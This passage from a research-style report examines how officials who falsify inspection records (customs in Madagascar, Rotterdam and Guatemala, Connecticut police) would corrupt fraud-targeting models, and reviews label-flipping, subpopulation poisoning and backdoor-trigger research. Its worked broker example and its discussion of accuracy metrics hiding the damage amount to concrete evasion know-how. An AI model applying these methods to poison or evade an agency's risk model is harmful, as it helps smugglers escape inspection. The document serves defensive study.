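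Where GasyNet had not already issued valuation advice, the comments raised the share of declarations with recorded fraud by 3.1 percentage points and tax revenue by about 1%. The revenue gain was smaller where more than $10,000 of tax was at stake and inspectors could expect the largest bribes. The monitoring marks led inspectors to scan more shipments, but not to report more fraud or collect more tax. The trial followed a period of strikes and overlapped with a presidential election, so inspectors may have expected that the managers threatening to review their work would lose their jobs.

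Valuation advice had a much larger effect. In a separate analysis of data from 2016 to 2018, the researchers estimated that it raised recorded fraud by 21.7 percentage points. Without this advice, inspectors must have failed to record a great deal of fraud. Some may not have known what the goods were worth, while others may have known but reported the fraud only when a document on file would have made their silence look suspicious.

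### What a model would learn from these records

Nobody in these studies trained a model on the inspection results. Chalendard and colleagues used GasyNet's risk scores but did not examine how GasyNet produces them. The effect on a model must therefore be inferred from the records.

In the raw figures, inspectors recorded fraud in 13% of the steered declarations and 8% of the others, so a model trained on those labels would probably still rate the steered declarations as riskier than average rather than as safe.

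It would underrate them, however. The average excess interaction share among flagged declarations was 0.11, and multiplying this by the regression result of 0.275 gives about 3 percentage points. If inspectors had treated these declarations like comparable ones, they would have recorded fraud in about 16% of them instead of 13%. An agency that physically inspected everything with a predicted fraud rate above 15% would have opened these containers at 16% but not at 13%.

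By this calculation, only about 140 fraud labels are missing, compared with roughly 3,800 that inspectors recorded, so overall accuracy would hardly change. But the calculation uses the treatment of other declarations as its baseline, and inspectors missed plenty of fraud in those too. Anne, Chalendard and colleagues (2023) found that tariff enforcement in Madagascar is ineffective and reduces revenue losses only marginally. A model trained to predict recorded fraud would learn which declarations inspectors were willing and able to report as fraudulent.

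Steering can make even the honest labels misleading. Suppose that 40 of the broker's 200 declarations are fraudulent. The broker arranges for 20 of these to be among the 34 declarations that go to the friendly inspector, who records fraud in only four. Honest inspectors get the other 166 and correctly find the remaining 20 frauds. The friendly inspector's fraud rate (4 in 34) and the honest inspectors' rate (20 in 166) are both about 12%, so a model would learn that the broker's fraud rate is 12% when it is really 20%.

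The example is invented, but the records suggest that brokers did something similar. Even after the researchers controlled for the broker and the inspector, riskier declarations were more likely to go to an inspector whom the broker met too often. Importers who used several brokers also tended to give their riskiest shipments to the brokers with the most excess interaction.

False records can corrupt features as well as labels. A common way to spot undervaluation is to compare a declared price with the median price for similar imports. When inspectors accept low prices, those prices enter the records and may pull the median down, so the next undervalued shipment looks normal. The researchers worried about this, which is partly why they preferred prices from exporting countries. Without a correction for weight, the estimated revenue loss was 0.9% with Madagascar's own prices and 2.3% with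 the exporters' prices. A model given only the domestic prices would miss much of the undervaluation.

Training a model only on results from an agency's best inspectors may not avoid these problems. At Toamasina, choosing inspectors by tax collected per declaration would have favoured those most involved in the scheme.

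## Other cases of staff falsifying records or risk settings

While the brokers at Toamasina wanted a friendly inspector, smugglers in Rotterdam paid a customs officer to prevent any inspection of their containers. The officer, whom the Dutch press calls Gerrit G., worked in the department that selects containers for screening before they arrive. According to DutchNews.nl's *Corrupt customs officer jailed for 14 years for pivotal role in Rotterdam* (2017), he removed his clients' deliveries from the system in return for 7.5% of the value of the drugs. He earned at least €3.5 million, which at that rate implies drugs worth about €47 million.

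Police arrested the customs officer in April 2015 after they intercepted 400 kg of cocaine. A Rotterdam court sentenced him to 14 years in prison for his part in two transports totalling 3,400 kg (NL Times, *Former customs officer gets 14 years for drug trafficking at Rotterdam port*, 2017). He had admitted to at least five transports, according to DutchNews.nl's *There are more corrupt customs officials at Rotterdam port* (2015). The authorities had seized the drugs in both transports that led to his conviction, and shipments that got through presumably left much less evidence.

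### Containers that nobody inspected

In a second Rotterdam case, officers found 1,516 kg of cocaine in a shipment of mangos, and police arrested a customs officer, Hassan O. Prosecutors told the court that he had marked the container as having passed controls, although the ship had not yet reached the port. They asked for 12 years in prison if the court convicted him, according to NL Times' *Customs agent linked to 1,500 kg cocaine bust could get 12 years* (2020).

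Investigators also found that someone had used the customs officer's login to release another container two months before his arrest, while it was still at sea. *Arrested customs officer linked to second suspected drug transport* (NL Times, 2019) reports that an unknown company collected the container and 50 boxes disappeared from it, but a sniffer dog still reacted to the empty container. The impossible timing was in the logs all along, but apparently nobody noticed it until police had a suspect.

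These two methods would affect a risk-targeting model differently. A container that Gerrit G. took out of selection has no inspection result, so a model that learns only from inspected containers would learn nothing from it. Laporte's weighted score, however, divides an importer's infractions by all of its declarations, including those for unopened containers. If the shirt importer with two infractions in 50 declarations had another 50 containers pass unopened in the same year, its infraction rate would fall from 4% to 2% and its score from 0.028 to 0.018, the same drop that one false "no fraud" entry caused earlier.

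The entry prosecutors attributed to Hassan O. could do more damage because it records a check that never took place. If the agency counts every container that passed controls as inspected and clean, the entry becomes a false label.

Smugglers can also influence the records without a corrupt officer. The 2015 report from DutchNews.nl describes criminals who tip off the authorities about a small shipment, or a rival's, so that another shipment can get through while officers are busy. The intercepted shipment is correctly labelled as fraud, but the smugglers have chosen which fraud enters the training data.

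### Waived duties and invented refunds

In Guatemala, a network called La Línea ("The Line") let businesses avoid import duties in exchange for bribes. Otto Pérez Molina, president from 2012 to 2015, and his vice president, Roxana Baldetti, each received a 16-year sentence in December 2022. The court found that both knew about the scheme, according to MercoPress' *Former Guatemalan President and VP convicted in corruption probe* (2022), but acquitted them of illegal enrichment. Pérez Molina said he would appeal.

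AP's *Guatemalan court convicts ex-president of fraud, conspiracy* reports about $1 million in bribes, about $2 million in lost revenue, and around 30 other people implicated, including customs officials. By these figures, the businesses paid about half of what they saved. International IDEA's *Former President found guilty and sentenced in corruption scandal* (2022) explains that the findings came from a wider inquiry into government corruption, which a United Nations commission initially supported. An internal complaint would have had little chance of success because the people at the top were part of the scheme.

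The effect of such a scheme on a model would depend on how staff waived the duties. If they accepted a false value or tariff code, the declaration would enter the records as correct, and the false value could lower the reference price for later shipments. If they failed to collect the duties, the declaration and inspection result might both be accurate, and only the payment records would be wrong.

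Harriette Walters, a manager in the Washington, D.C. tax office, used false paperwork for nearly two decades to issue property tax refunds that the city did not owe. She and her accomplices took more than $48 million. The scheme ended in 2007 after a bank employee became suspicious of a refund cheque, and in 2009 a federal court sentenced Walters to 17½ years in prison.

Walters did not need to influence whom the office audited, so the case provides little evidence about audit selection. But tax agencies also use models to detect fraudulent refund claims. If an agency trained such a model on past refunds and treated every approved refund as legitimate, the model would also learn from the false ones.

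### Traffic stops that never happened

Police officers have falsified records without being paid to do so. In 2018, leaders of the Connecticut State Police discovered that several troopers had created hundreds of fake traffic tickets to appear more productive, according to CT Mirror. The leaders suspended one trooper for ten days and another for two days. Two others retired before the investigation ended. The public found out only in 2022, when local journalists reported it.

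The news coverage prompted researchers at the University of Connecticut to check the whole force. They already used traffic stop records to look for racial profiling. Real tickets also go to the state court system, so an invented ticket should appear in the profiling data but not in the court's. The researchers reviewed more than 800,000 infractions that 1,301 troopers had submitted between 2014 and 2021. They reported with high confidence that at least 25,966 records, about 3% of the total, "were falsified", according to Insurance Journal's *Audit Finds Connecticut State Police Falsified Traffic Stop Data* (2023).

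The researchers called any record that did not reflect a real traffic stop "falsified", whether or not the error was deliberate, as another CT Mirror article explains. They could not tell from the data why a record was wrong. A law firm hired by the governor and led by a former federal prosecutor later concluded that most troopers probably had not falsified records on purpose. It blamed carelessness, poor supervision and inadequate training, along with serious failures by senior officials.

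Federal authorities closed their own criminal investigation in 2024 without bringing charges, and did not tell the state why. Six troopers and a constable still faced possible discipline then, according to Governing's *Feds Close Investigation into Connecticut’s Fake Traffic Tickets*. The governor saw the outcome as vindicating the force. Ken Barone, who directs the profiling project, replied that the project's job was to determine whether the records were accurate, not whether the errors were intentional.

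Both findings can be right if a handful of troopers lied and many others were careless. Lies and careless errors would both distort a model trained on the records.

The motive was clearer in Hartford, Connecticut, where an internal police investigation accused an officer of reporting nearly 200 traffic stops that nobody could verify and claiming 31 more citations than he had issued. The investigators' report said he admitted falsifying his figures because he did not want to disappoint his supervisors, according to Connecticut Public (2023). Pressure to be productive gives an officer a reason to invent stops and offences, unlike bribes from smugglers, which buy records that make a shipment look clean.

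### Whether false police records reached predictive models

The Connecticut records went to researchers who monitored the police, not to a model that chose whom to stop. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) examined whether records from troubled police departments had reached predictive policing systems, which forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. They identified 13 US jurisdictions that had used or developed such a system around the time official investigations or court settlements documented corrupt, biased or illegal policing. In nine of them, data from the period of misconduct was available to the system, and in the other four the evidence was inconclusive.

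In this study, "dirty data" includes invented crimes and planted evidence, but also accurate records of biased or unlawful stops. The nine jurisdictions are therefore not nine cases of falsification. A system may also never have used the data available to it. For example, some vendors say they leave out arrests and stops because these depend heavily on officers' choices.

Chicago provides the strongest link between false police records and a system that ranks people by risk. From 2012 its police used versions of the Strategic Subject List, which ranked people by their risk of being a victim or offender in a shooting. A version made public in 2017 included 398,684 people. The list used eight kinds of information, including a person's previous arrests for violent, weapons and drug offences. During the same period, federal investigators found that some Chicago officers wrote false or inaccurate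 reports, a few of which led to false arrests and convictions.

An officer could therefore raise someone's score without touching the model, by filing a false report that led to an arrest. The arrest would count towards the score as a feature rather than a label, and would make an innocent person look riskier. The trader in the earlier example who received a false infraction would at least see the fine and could appeal. People on Chicago's list would have found it harder to object, because the police fought to keep the list secret.

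Richardson and colleagues write in their abstract that dirty data was "ingested directly" into Chicago's system, but in the body of the article they write that strong evidence suggests this. The abstract's wording seems fair for unlawful arrests in general, since the list counted arrests from a department that was making unlawful ones. It is too strong for deliberately false reports, because the researchers did not trace any particular false report to a score. They therefore cannot show how many scores were wrong or by how much.

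The evidence from New Orleans is weaker. The city had a contract with the data company Palantir from 2012 to 2018, and officials' slides listed police reports and the cards officers filled in after stops among the sources for Palantir's system. Federal investigators had already found inconsistencies in data from those cards, and Richardson and colleagues found no sign that anyone had cleaned the data first. They point out that the system identified mostly young Black men as the victims and perpetrators of gang violence, the same group that police had targeted unfairly. They accept that there could be other explanations, and an accurate analysis of the city's shootings might have produced the same description. The overlap is therefore not good evidence that false records affected the system.

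New York shows that police can distort data in two directions at once. More than a hundred retired senior officers told researchers that pressure to reduce crime had led some commanders to manipulate the statistics. Some went to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints. Officers also planted drugs on innocent people or falsified records to meet quotas for arrests and summonses. Such data would understate serious crime and overstate minor offences, so a model trained on it could send patrols to the wrong places. Richardson and colleagues did not establish that this happened in New York's own system.

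### How criminal groups recruit customs staff

In customs, outsiders often put pressure on staff, whereas nobody bribed the Connecticut troopers. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) used interviews, court cases and published research to study corruption around cocaine smuggling in Rotterdam. It found that traffickers use corruption particularly to get containers through screening and security checks on arrival, and to get the drugs out of the port. According to a summary by the institute, customs officers are attractive to traffickers because they know the procedures, have access to the systems and can make decisions on their own.

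The study also found that better detection gives traffickers more reason to corrupt staff. A smuggler who expects officers to miss the container has little reason to pay one of them. If a model selects containers more accurately, the people who can change its selections become more valuable to traffickers. The Basel Institute on Governance adds that new control measures may change which employees are most vulnerable. If software takes over decisions officers used to make, traffickers may turn to risk analysts and IT staff, much as the brokers at Toamasina apparently did.

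Outsiders can sometimes edit records directly once an employee has let them in. In a Dutch case, a hacker's group persuaded a port terminal employee to help and installed software that gave it remote access. It could then monitor containers, manipulate the gate systems and issue entry credentials. Port Technology's *Dutch court jails hacker over port cocaine smuggling* reports that the court also convicted the hacker of helping to fabricate transport documents and electronic records in Portbase, the Dutch ports' logistics platform. Customs staff may rely on the same shipping data when they assess a container, although the terminal employee did not work for customs.

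Europol, the European Union's police agency, has found similar methods across organised crime. Its 2025 threat assessment warned that criminals recruit online and target people with access to important digital systems, according to European Interest's *Europol’s report reveals how organised crime’s DNA is changing*. In a 2026 report on the 200 most persistent criminal networks, Europol listed systematic corruption and intimidation among their shared characteristics. It also found that 85% of them use legitimate businesses to support or hide their activities (Eunews, 2026). A real company with years of honest imports would be especially useful for evading a risk-targeting model, because it would already have a low risk score.

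The Europol figures are not specific to customs, and the Rotterdam study is better evidence of how corruption works than of how common it is. Criminals also do not always recruit the officer. A court in Antwerp sentenced a 32-year-old customs officer to 14 years for keeping containers with nearly 11 tonnes of cocaine from inspection, and the Belgian broadcaster BRF reported that he led the gang.

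### Whether anyone has deliberately poisoned an agency's model

None of the officials in these cases is known to have tried to manipulate a machine-learning model. The Rotterdam officer wanted his clients' containers to pass, the Washington manager wanted refund money, and the Connecticut troopers wanted better productivity figures. Their false records could have affected a model, but only incidentally.

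These cases are poor evidence about deliberate poisoning of training data, partly because most are too old. The La Línea scheme and Gerrit G.'s smuggling both ended in 2015. Even in mid-2024, the WCO's survey found that few customs administrations had fully deployed machine learning. Most of the officials who falsified records before then probably had no machine-learning model to poison.

More recent cases might also go unrecognised, because investigators cannot tell from a false label alone why someone entered it. Prosecutors can convict an officer of bribery or smuggling without asking whether the officer also meant to manipulate a model, and they have little reason to examine the model when they already have seized cocaine as evidence. An agency that discovered data poisoning might keep it quiet to avoid embarrassment and to stop others from copying the method.

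These cases were discovered when police intercepted drugs, a bank employee questioned a cheque, and researchers compared two databases. None of them examined how a model behaved. A developer who planted a backdoor might not leave a suspicious payment or a mismatched record, and could go unnoticed for years.

Still, finding no public cases would be evidence against deliberate poisoning being common. Suppose each case had an independent 5% chance of becoming public. If there had been ten cases, the chance that all stayed secret would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 100 cases, it would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A thorough search that found nothing would therefore be only weak evidence against there being a few cases, but would make hundreds unlikely.

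The 5% figure is only an illustration. If each case had a 1% chance of exposure, there would be a 37% chance that all 100 stayed secret. The cases also may not be independent, since one method that nobody knows how to detect could hide all of them.

The chance of exposure may not be tiny, at least where organised crime is involved. Much of the evidence against the hacker in the Dutch port case came from messages on Sky ECC, an encrypted phone service that police shut down in 2021. He had used it to describe his control over port operations and to guide accomplices through the hacking. Smugglers who paid an analyst to retrain a model would probably have to discuss it somewhere too. A developer who acted alone would leave no such messages.

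People who claim that deliberate poisoning is already common in enforcement agencies need direct evidence, such as a message in which an officer discusses the next round of training, or a code history that shows a developer adding a trigger. They cannot infer that poisoning is common from how many employees have access, or from how often staff falsify records for other reasons.

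## What false inspection results do to a model

Officials have falsified records for bribes and to look busy. The harm to a model depends on which records they falsify as well as how many. A few dozen false inspection results can hide a broker from the model almost completely if they all concern that broker, but they make almost no difference if they are scattered across the whole database.

### How training fits the labels

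To see how training fits a model's scores to the labels, take a group of n declarations that have the same features, of which k have the label "fraud". The model has to give all of them the same fraud probability, p. Many training programs choose p by minimising a quantity called cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident wrong answers heavily:

loss = −k ln p − (n − k) ln(1 − p).

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when k/p = (n − k)/(1 − p), so p = k/n. The best-fitting score is therefore the group's recorded fraud rate, whether or not the records are true. Real models usually pull the scores of small groups towards those of similar declarations, but large groups get scores close to their recorded rates.

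### One broker and 36 false results

Suppose a customs service trains a model on 10,000 inspected declarations, of which 400 are fraudulent. One broker filed 200 of the 10,000, and 40 of those 200 are fraudulent. A corrupt inspector recorded 36 of the 40 as clean.

The broker's apparent fraud rate falls from 40/200, or 20%, to 4/200, or 2%. All the other brokers together have 360 frauds in 9,800 declarations, or 3.7%. The broker used to look more than five times as risky as the rest and now looks about half as risky. If the agency inspects everything that scores above 5%, a typical shipment from this broker will clear without inspection.

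The inspector's 36 false results are only 0.36% of all labels and 9% of the fraud labels, but they are 90% of this broker's fraud labels, and that share determines the broker's score.

How far a learned score falls depends on the model. A logit model, one of the two kinds that Laporte tried, multiplies the odds of fraud by a weight for each feature. The broker's odds fall from 40:160 to 4:196, a factor of about 12. If the other features are unrelated to the broker, the retrained model will cut the odds on each of the broker's shipments by roughly the same factor. A shipment whose price and origin are suspicious enough that it would have scored 50% now scores 7.5%. That is still above the 5% threshold, so the false results protect ordinary-looking shipments better than suspicious ones.

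A decision tree might have had a branch for this broker. With a recorded rate of 2%, the broker no longer stands out much, so the training program may drop the branch. The broker's shipments would then get the same scores as similar goods from anyone else.

Some models don't use the broker's identity. Suppose the broker's 200 declarations are all for shoes, and the training set has 2,000 shoe declarations with 100 frauds. The false results lower the recorded fraud rate for shoes from 5% to 3.2%. This gives some protection to the broker, but also to every competitor who imports shoes.

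Other models use a summary of past fraud. *DATE* (Kim, Tsai and colleagues, 2020) describes a model for Nigeria's customs service that flags importers with a past fraud rate above the 90th percentile. It has similar risk indicators for brokers, tariff codes and countries of origin. If the cut-off for brokers were 8%, the corrupt inspector's client would lose the flag. In that case, 25 false results would have been enough, because they would leave 15 recorded frauds in 200, or 7.5%. Because the flag depends on rank, an honest broker just below the cut-off may receive it instead. The agency can also recalculate past fraud rates without retraining the model, so false results may protect the client sooner than they would through the labels alone.

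### Why targeted errors do more harm than random ones

The same 36 errors would have had very different effects if they had fallen elsewhere. The table gives the average result for each case.

| Where the 36 false results fall | Broker's recorded fraud rate | Other brokers' recorded fraud rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (all records are true) | 20.0% | 3.7% |
| At random among all 10,000 records | 20.2% | 4.0% |
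| Evenly among all 400 frauds | 18.2% | 3.3% |
| On 36 of the broker's 40 frauds | 2.0% | 3.7% |

Random errors mostly turn clean records into apparent frauds, because 96% of the records are clean. Only one or two of the 36 errors would hide a fraud, probably someone else's.

If each label has the same chance e of being wrong, a group with a true fraud rate p has an expected recorded rate of

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

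As long as e is below one half, a group with a higher true rate also has a higher recorded rate, so the groups keep the same ranking. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) relies on the related result that, with two classes, errors of this kind leave the best possible decision rule unchanged. *Label Noise* (2024) calls this property "immunity".

Immunity is only partly reassuring for customs because it concerns what a model would learn from unlimited data. If 5% of the labels in the example were wrong at random, there would be 480 false fraud labels and only 380 true ones. A small broker with ten honest declarations could easily look risky by chance.

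Missed frauds would also leave the ranking unchanged if every inspector missed the same share of every broker's frauds. All the recorded rates would shrink by the same proportion, as in the third row of the table. The corrupt inspector does more harm because the chance of a false label depends on the broker. Researchers call this feature-dependent noise, and the guarantee for random errors does not cover it.

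*Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (Eisenbürger, Otten and colleagues, 2024) measures how false labels affect boosted trees. This method, among the best for data in tables, builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers falsified 10 to 60% of the training labels in public datasets with nearly clean labels, then tested the models on true labels. The trees withstood random errors fairly well, but accuracy fell much faster when the errors consistently replaced one class with a particular other class.

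In the early rounds of training, the trees mostly predicted the true class and fitted the false labels only later, so stopping early reduced the damage. With 10% of labels wrong, a prediction for a mislabeled case was as likely to match the false label as the true one after about 95 rounds if the errors were random, but after only 60 if they were consistent.

Early stopping would probably help less against the corrupt inspector than against scattered errors. A scattered false label contradicts the labels of similar cases, so the program needs many trees to isolate it. The broker's 36 false labels are consistent with one another and outnumber the four true fraud labels, so even the first trees could fit them. This is a prediction, because Eisenbürger and colleagues did not test feature-dependent errors, which are harder to simulate.

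*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) formally distinguishes random from malicious errors. In both cases, chance decides which labels can be tampered with. Random noise flips each of those labels, whereas a malicious adversary chooses whether to flip each one and can take earlier choices into account. Even this adversary is weaker than some corrupt inspectors, because it cannot choose which labels it can reach. If 0.36% of labels were exposed at random, the adversary would on average reach fewer than one of the broker's 200 declarations. At Toamasina, brokers apparently arranged for their riskiest declarations to reach a friendly inspector.

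*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) lists an employee who can edit labels but not features as one realistic source of label-flipping attacks. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that attackers do more damage by choosing which labels to flip than by flipping them at random.

### Deleted records and falsified features

A data engineer could delete the 36 fraud records instead of relabelling them. The broker would then have 4 frauds in 164 declarations, or 2.4%, so deletion protects the broker almost as well as relabelling. The remaining labels would all be true, so an auditor who re-checked them would find no errors. To detect the deletion, the auditor would have to notice that records were missing.

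The broker could reach the same rate without false inspection results by filing more clean declarations, but this would take far more work. The broker would need to file 1,800 extra ones to bring 40 frauds down to 2% of the total.

An insider can also falsify the features without changing the labels. Suppose the engineer replaces the corrupt broker's code on the 36 fraud records with that of a broker who has gone out of business. Every fraud label is still correct, but the frauds now count against the defunct broker, and the corrupt broker's rate again falls to 2.4%.

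An insider could also target the recorded values of goods. The Nigerian data contained an accidental example of this kind of distortion. The customs system stores both the value the importer declared and the value officers set after an inspection, and because of a technical fault, Kim and colleagues received the corrected values for the fraudulent declarations instead of the declared ones. These averaged 66% more than the values of typical declarations, partly because officers had raised them. A model trained on this data could learn that a high value suggests fraud, although a dishonest importer would declare a low one.

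To check how much this mattered, Kim and colleagues multiplied the values on the fraudulent records by 0.6 and retrained the model. Inspecting the top-scoring 5% of declarations then recovered 78% of the available extra revenue, down from 84%. The drop was fairly small, but in this test the training and test records had the same kind of correction. If an insider falsified only the training records, the new declarations the model scored would not match the records it was trained on.

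In some models, a falsified feature can affect the scores of more than one record. Singh and colleagues' customs model, for example, links declarations that share an importer or a tariff code, and uses the features of past linked declarations to score a new one. A false weight or value on one declaration could therefore affect the scores of several others.

### Why overall accuracy hides the damage

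Accuracy is the share of cases that a model classifies correctly. Suppose a group makes up a fraction b of the test cases. If the model is right on a share g of that group and a share r of the rest, then

accuracy = b × g + (1 − b) × r.

Suppose a group makes up a share b of all cases, and the model gets a share g of the group's cases right. If the model starts to get every case in the group wrong and nothing else changes, its overall accuracy falls by b × g. Since g cannot exceed 1, the loss is at most b.

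The broker files 2% of declarations, so misclassifying all of them would lower overall accuracy by at most 2 points. The actual drop would be smaller, because the model still correctly classifies the broker's clean shipments. If it used to catch all 40 of the broker's frauds and now misses every one, accuracy falls by 0.4 points. A model that labeled every declaration clean would catch no fraud and still be 96% accurate.

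Dahme (2025) gives the same bound in *Poisoned Acoustics* and illustrates it with an experiment. The data were about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at junctions in Melbourne, 84% of them cars and fewer than 3% trucks. Dahme changed the label on 48 truck recordings to "car", trained a neural network to identify vehicles by their sound, and tested it on truck recordings not used in training. The network classified 95.7% of these as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

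The 48 labels were 0.5% of the data but about 26% of the roughly 182 trucks in the training set. The 95.7% is an average of three runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 88% to 100%. At most about 80 trucks remained for testing.

The result is surprisingly strong. About 74% of the training trucks still had the right label, so a model that fitted the labels well should still have classified most trucks correctly. The unchanged accuracy is also odd. Dahme reports that the clean model almost never mistook a truck for a car. If it recognised most trucks, misclassifying nearly all of them should have lowered accuracy by more than 2 points, unless the model improved on other vehicles. Always answering "car" would have scored about 84%, so the clean model may not have been good at recognising trucks. Dahme also lists 192 changed truck labels at the highest dose, which is more than the number of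 trucks available for training. The experiment illustrates the bound well but is weak evidence for how few labels an attacker needs.

A large enough test can still reveal a small loss of accuracy, so Dahme's description of such attacks as "provably invisible" to accuracy monitoring is too strong. A customs service can also measure the share of frauds that the model catches. In the broker example, if the model had previously caught every fraud, this share would fall from 100% to 90% overall and to zero for the broker.

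These measures only work if the labels in the test set are true. Suppose the test set contains another 200 of the broker's declarations, 40 of them fraudulent, and the inspector, still protecting the broker, has again labelled 36 of the frauds "clean". A poisoned model calls all 200 clean. It is right about 160 of them but matches the recorded label on 196, so it scores 98%. An ideal model that flags exactly the 40 frauds matches the label on only 164 and scores 82%, because the test counts 36 of its correct flags as false alarms.

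On a test set of 10,000 declarations, the poisoned model would appear 0.32 points more accurate than the ideal one. Managers who compared the two would choose the poisoned model, and the performance report would support their choice. The laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know the true labels. A customs service has to rely on inspection results, and it gets none for shipments that the model no longer selects.

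### How few labels can change a prediction

In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of label changes that could alter a model's answer on a single case. They studied linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. In one example, changing the labels of two out of about 1,400 training images could make the model classify a handwritten 0 as a 4.

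They proved that finding the exact minimum is NP-complete, which makes an exact search impractical for large datasets, so they calculated lower and upper bounds instead. For the upper bound, they added many copies of the target case with the desired answer, trained a classifier, and counted how many of the original labels it got wrong. Across 15 datasets, the average upper bound ranged from about 1% of the training labels for the digits to 31% for a table of loan applicants. For a census table of 80,136 people, the average upper bound was about 2,540 labels, or 3%, while the average lower bound was 87.

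These figures are a poor guide to what an attacker would need. The definition requires a classifier that fits every label after the changes, so it also counts cases that an ordinary linear classifier would have got wrong anyway. In messy data such as loan records, these could be a large share of the total. But changing the labels does not guarantee success, because training may produce a different classifier. When Gupta and colleagues changed the labels and retrained, they got the desired answer for 93% of the loan cases, but only 33% of the census cases and 17% of the digits.

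The attack closest to protecting a broker targets a whole group. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) tested such an attack on a small neural network that used a census table with 48,843 rows to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They divided people into 100 groups by similarity and added wrongly labelled rows resembling one group. With 48 false rows, accuracy on the worst-hit group fell by 66.7 percentage points, and the five worst-hit groups lost an average of 36.7 points. In a test with half as many false rows, accuracy outside the targeted groups fell by only about 1.4 points.

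These results are for the most vulnerable groups, and many others were less affected. At the highest dose, the researchers added two false rows for each genuine one in the group. The corrupt inspector replaces true labels instead of adding false rows, so each false result also removes evidence against the broker.

*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) found that, in linear models, a group was vulnerable if a model could misclassify it and still fit the clean training data almost as well. With a broker code, a model can classify one broker's shipments as safe without changing its predictions for anyone else's, so the fit worsens only on that broker's records. After the inspector has falsified those records, classifying the broker's shipments as safe improves the fit.

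Jagielski and colleagues also proved a limit on automatic defences. If a model makes a separate decision for each of k groups in a dataset of n records, there is an attack with at most n/k false records that changes the model more than half the time. With 10,000 records and 50 groups, that is at most 200. This is because once a group contains as many false records as true ones, no calculation on those records alone can distinguish them. The proof does not cover defences that involve people, such as having someone reinspect the goods.

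### Whether some models resist better

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared three common models on two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. They replaced 5, 10 or 20% of the 8,000 training labels with random wrong ones and tested on 2,000 images with true labels. The table gives the largest fall in accuracy at any of the three rates.

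| Model | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (logit) | 7.1 points | 5.0 points |
| Linear support vector machine | 5.0 points | 6.6 points |
| Random forest | 0.8 points | 0.7 points |

A random forest trains many decision trees on different samples of the data and combines their votes, so a scattered error affects only some of the votes. Khan and Abusaqer ran each test once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. For example, the support vector machine did slightly worse on clothing with 10% false labels than with 20%. But the gap between the forest and the two linear models is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

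But the ranking may not hold for other data. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025), a random forest's accuracy fell in almost a straight line until about 60% of the labels were false. The support vector machine was more robust than the forest, and gradient boosting also held up well.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer kind of model that does not need training on each new table, because it reads a set of labelled examples along with the case it has to classify. The researchers relabelled some malicious network traffic as harmless, the same kind of one-way error that a bribed inspector makes. With 10% false labels, both models tested remained more than 99% accurate. With 20%, one still scored 98.9%, while the other fell to an average of 88.2% and varied a lot between runs. XGBoost, a widely used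 boosted-tree program, also scored well, but it was trained only on clean labels in this experiment, so its result does not show how false labels affect boosted trees.

These comparisons all measure overall accuracy, and the researchers did not aim the errors at one group. A model that does well in them could still do badly in the broker example. Combining many trees cancels out errors in different directions, but the inspector's errors are all in the same direction. Flexible models may be more vulnerable, because they can learn a separate rule for one broker. Jagielski and colleagues generally found their attacks more effective on larger models. On one image collection, the five worst-hit groups lost 62 points of accuracy in a large network and 33 in a small one at the same dose.

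### What carries over to customs records

A broker's recorded fraud rate depends only on the records, so 36 false results lower it from 20% to 2% in any system that calculates this rate. The accuracy bound also holds for any kind of model.

The attack success rates do not carry over to customs data. None of these attacks were tested on customs records, and most of the datasets had nearly clean labels before the researchers falsified any, whereas customs labels already contain many missed frauds. The experimental datasets also tend to have more balanced classes. In Nassiri and colleagues' experiment, half of the examples were malicious, whereas 3.8% of the Nigerian declarations were fraudulent.

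Customs models also have other evidence, which could limit the damage. When Kim and colleagues selected declarations only by the importer's past fraud rate, 11% of the top-scoring 1% were fraudulent, compared with 93% for their full model. For importers who did not appear in the training data, inspecting the riskiest 5% of declarations caught 90% of frauds. A broker who only erased an incriminating history might therefore still be caught because of a suspicious price or weight. These results may somewhat overstate the model's performance, since the corrected values could have made frauds easier to spot.

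Besides erasing a history, false clean results give the model examples of suspicious combinations of price and weight that apparently turned out to be harmless. The model may learn to ignore such a combination if only one broker's shipments have it, but if hundreds of other traders' frauds look the same, their true labels will outweigh the false ones.

A customs service could find out which happens in its own system by relabeling most of one broker's known frauds as clean in old records, retraining a copy of the model on them, and comparing the two models' scores for that broker's later shipments. Kim and colleagues have published their code and a synthetic dataset, so outside researchers could try a version of this. The main fields they list for the Nigerian data include the importer, the broker and the customs office, but not the inspector. To simulate one corrupt officer realistically,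 a customs service would have to add the name of the person who wrote each label.

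## Hidden triggers and direct changes to the model

The 36 false results in the broker example lower the score of every shipment the broker sends, and anyone who compares its scores before and after retraining can see the drop. A backdoor lowers a score only when the declaration contains the trigger, so the broker's other scores don't drop. Its recorded fraud rate stays at 20%, and officers keep opening its containers. The broker could accept inspections all year and use the trigger only for the one container it needs to get through uninspected.

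As with false results, the score depends on a group's recorded fraud rate, but here the group is the declarations that contain the trigger. If the training set has 50 of them, all labelled "no fraud", the group's recorded fraud rate is 0, and a decision tree can give the group its own branch. If no honest declaration contains the trigger, the scores of honest declarations stay the same, and so does the model's accuracy in ordinary tests.

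### What a trigger looks like in a table

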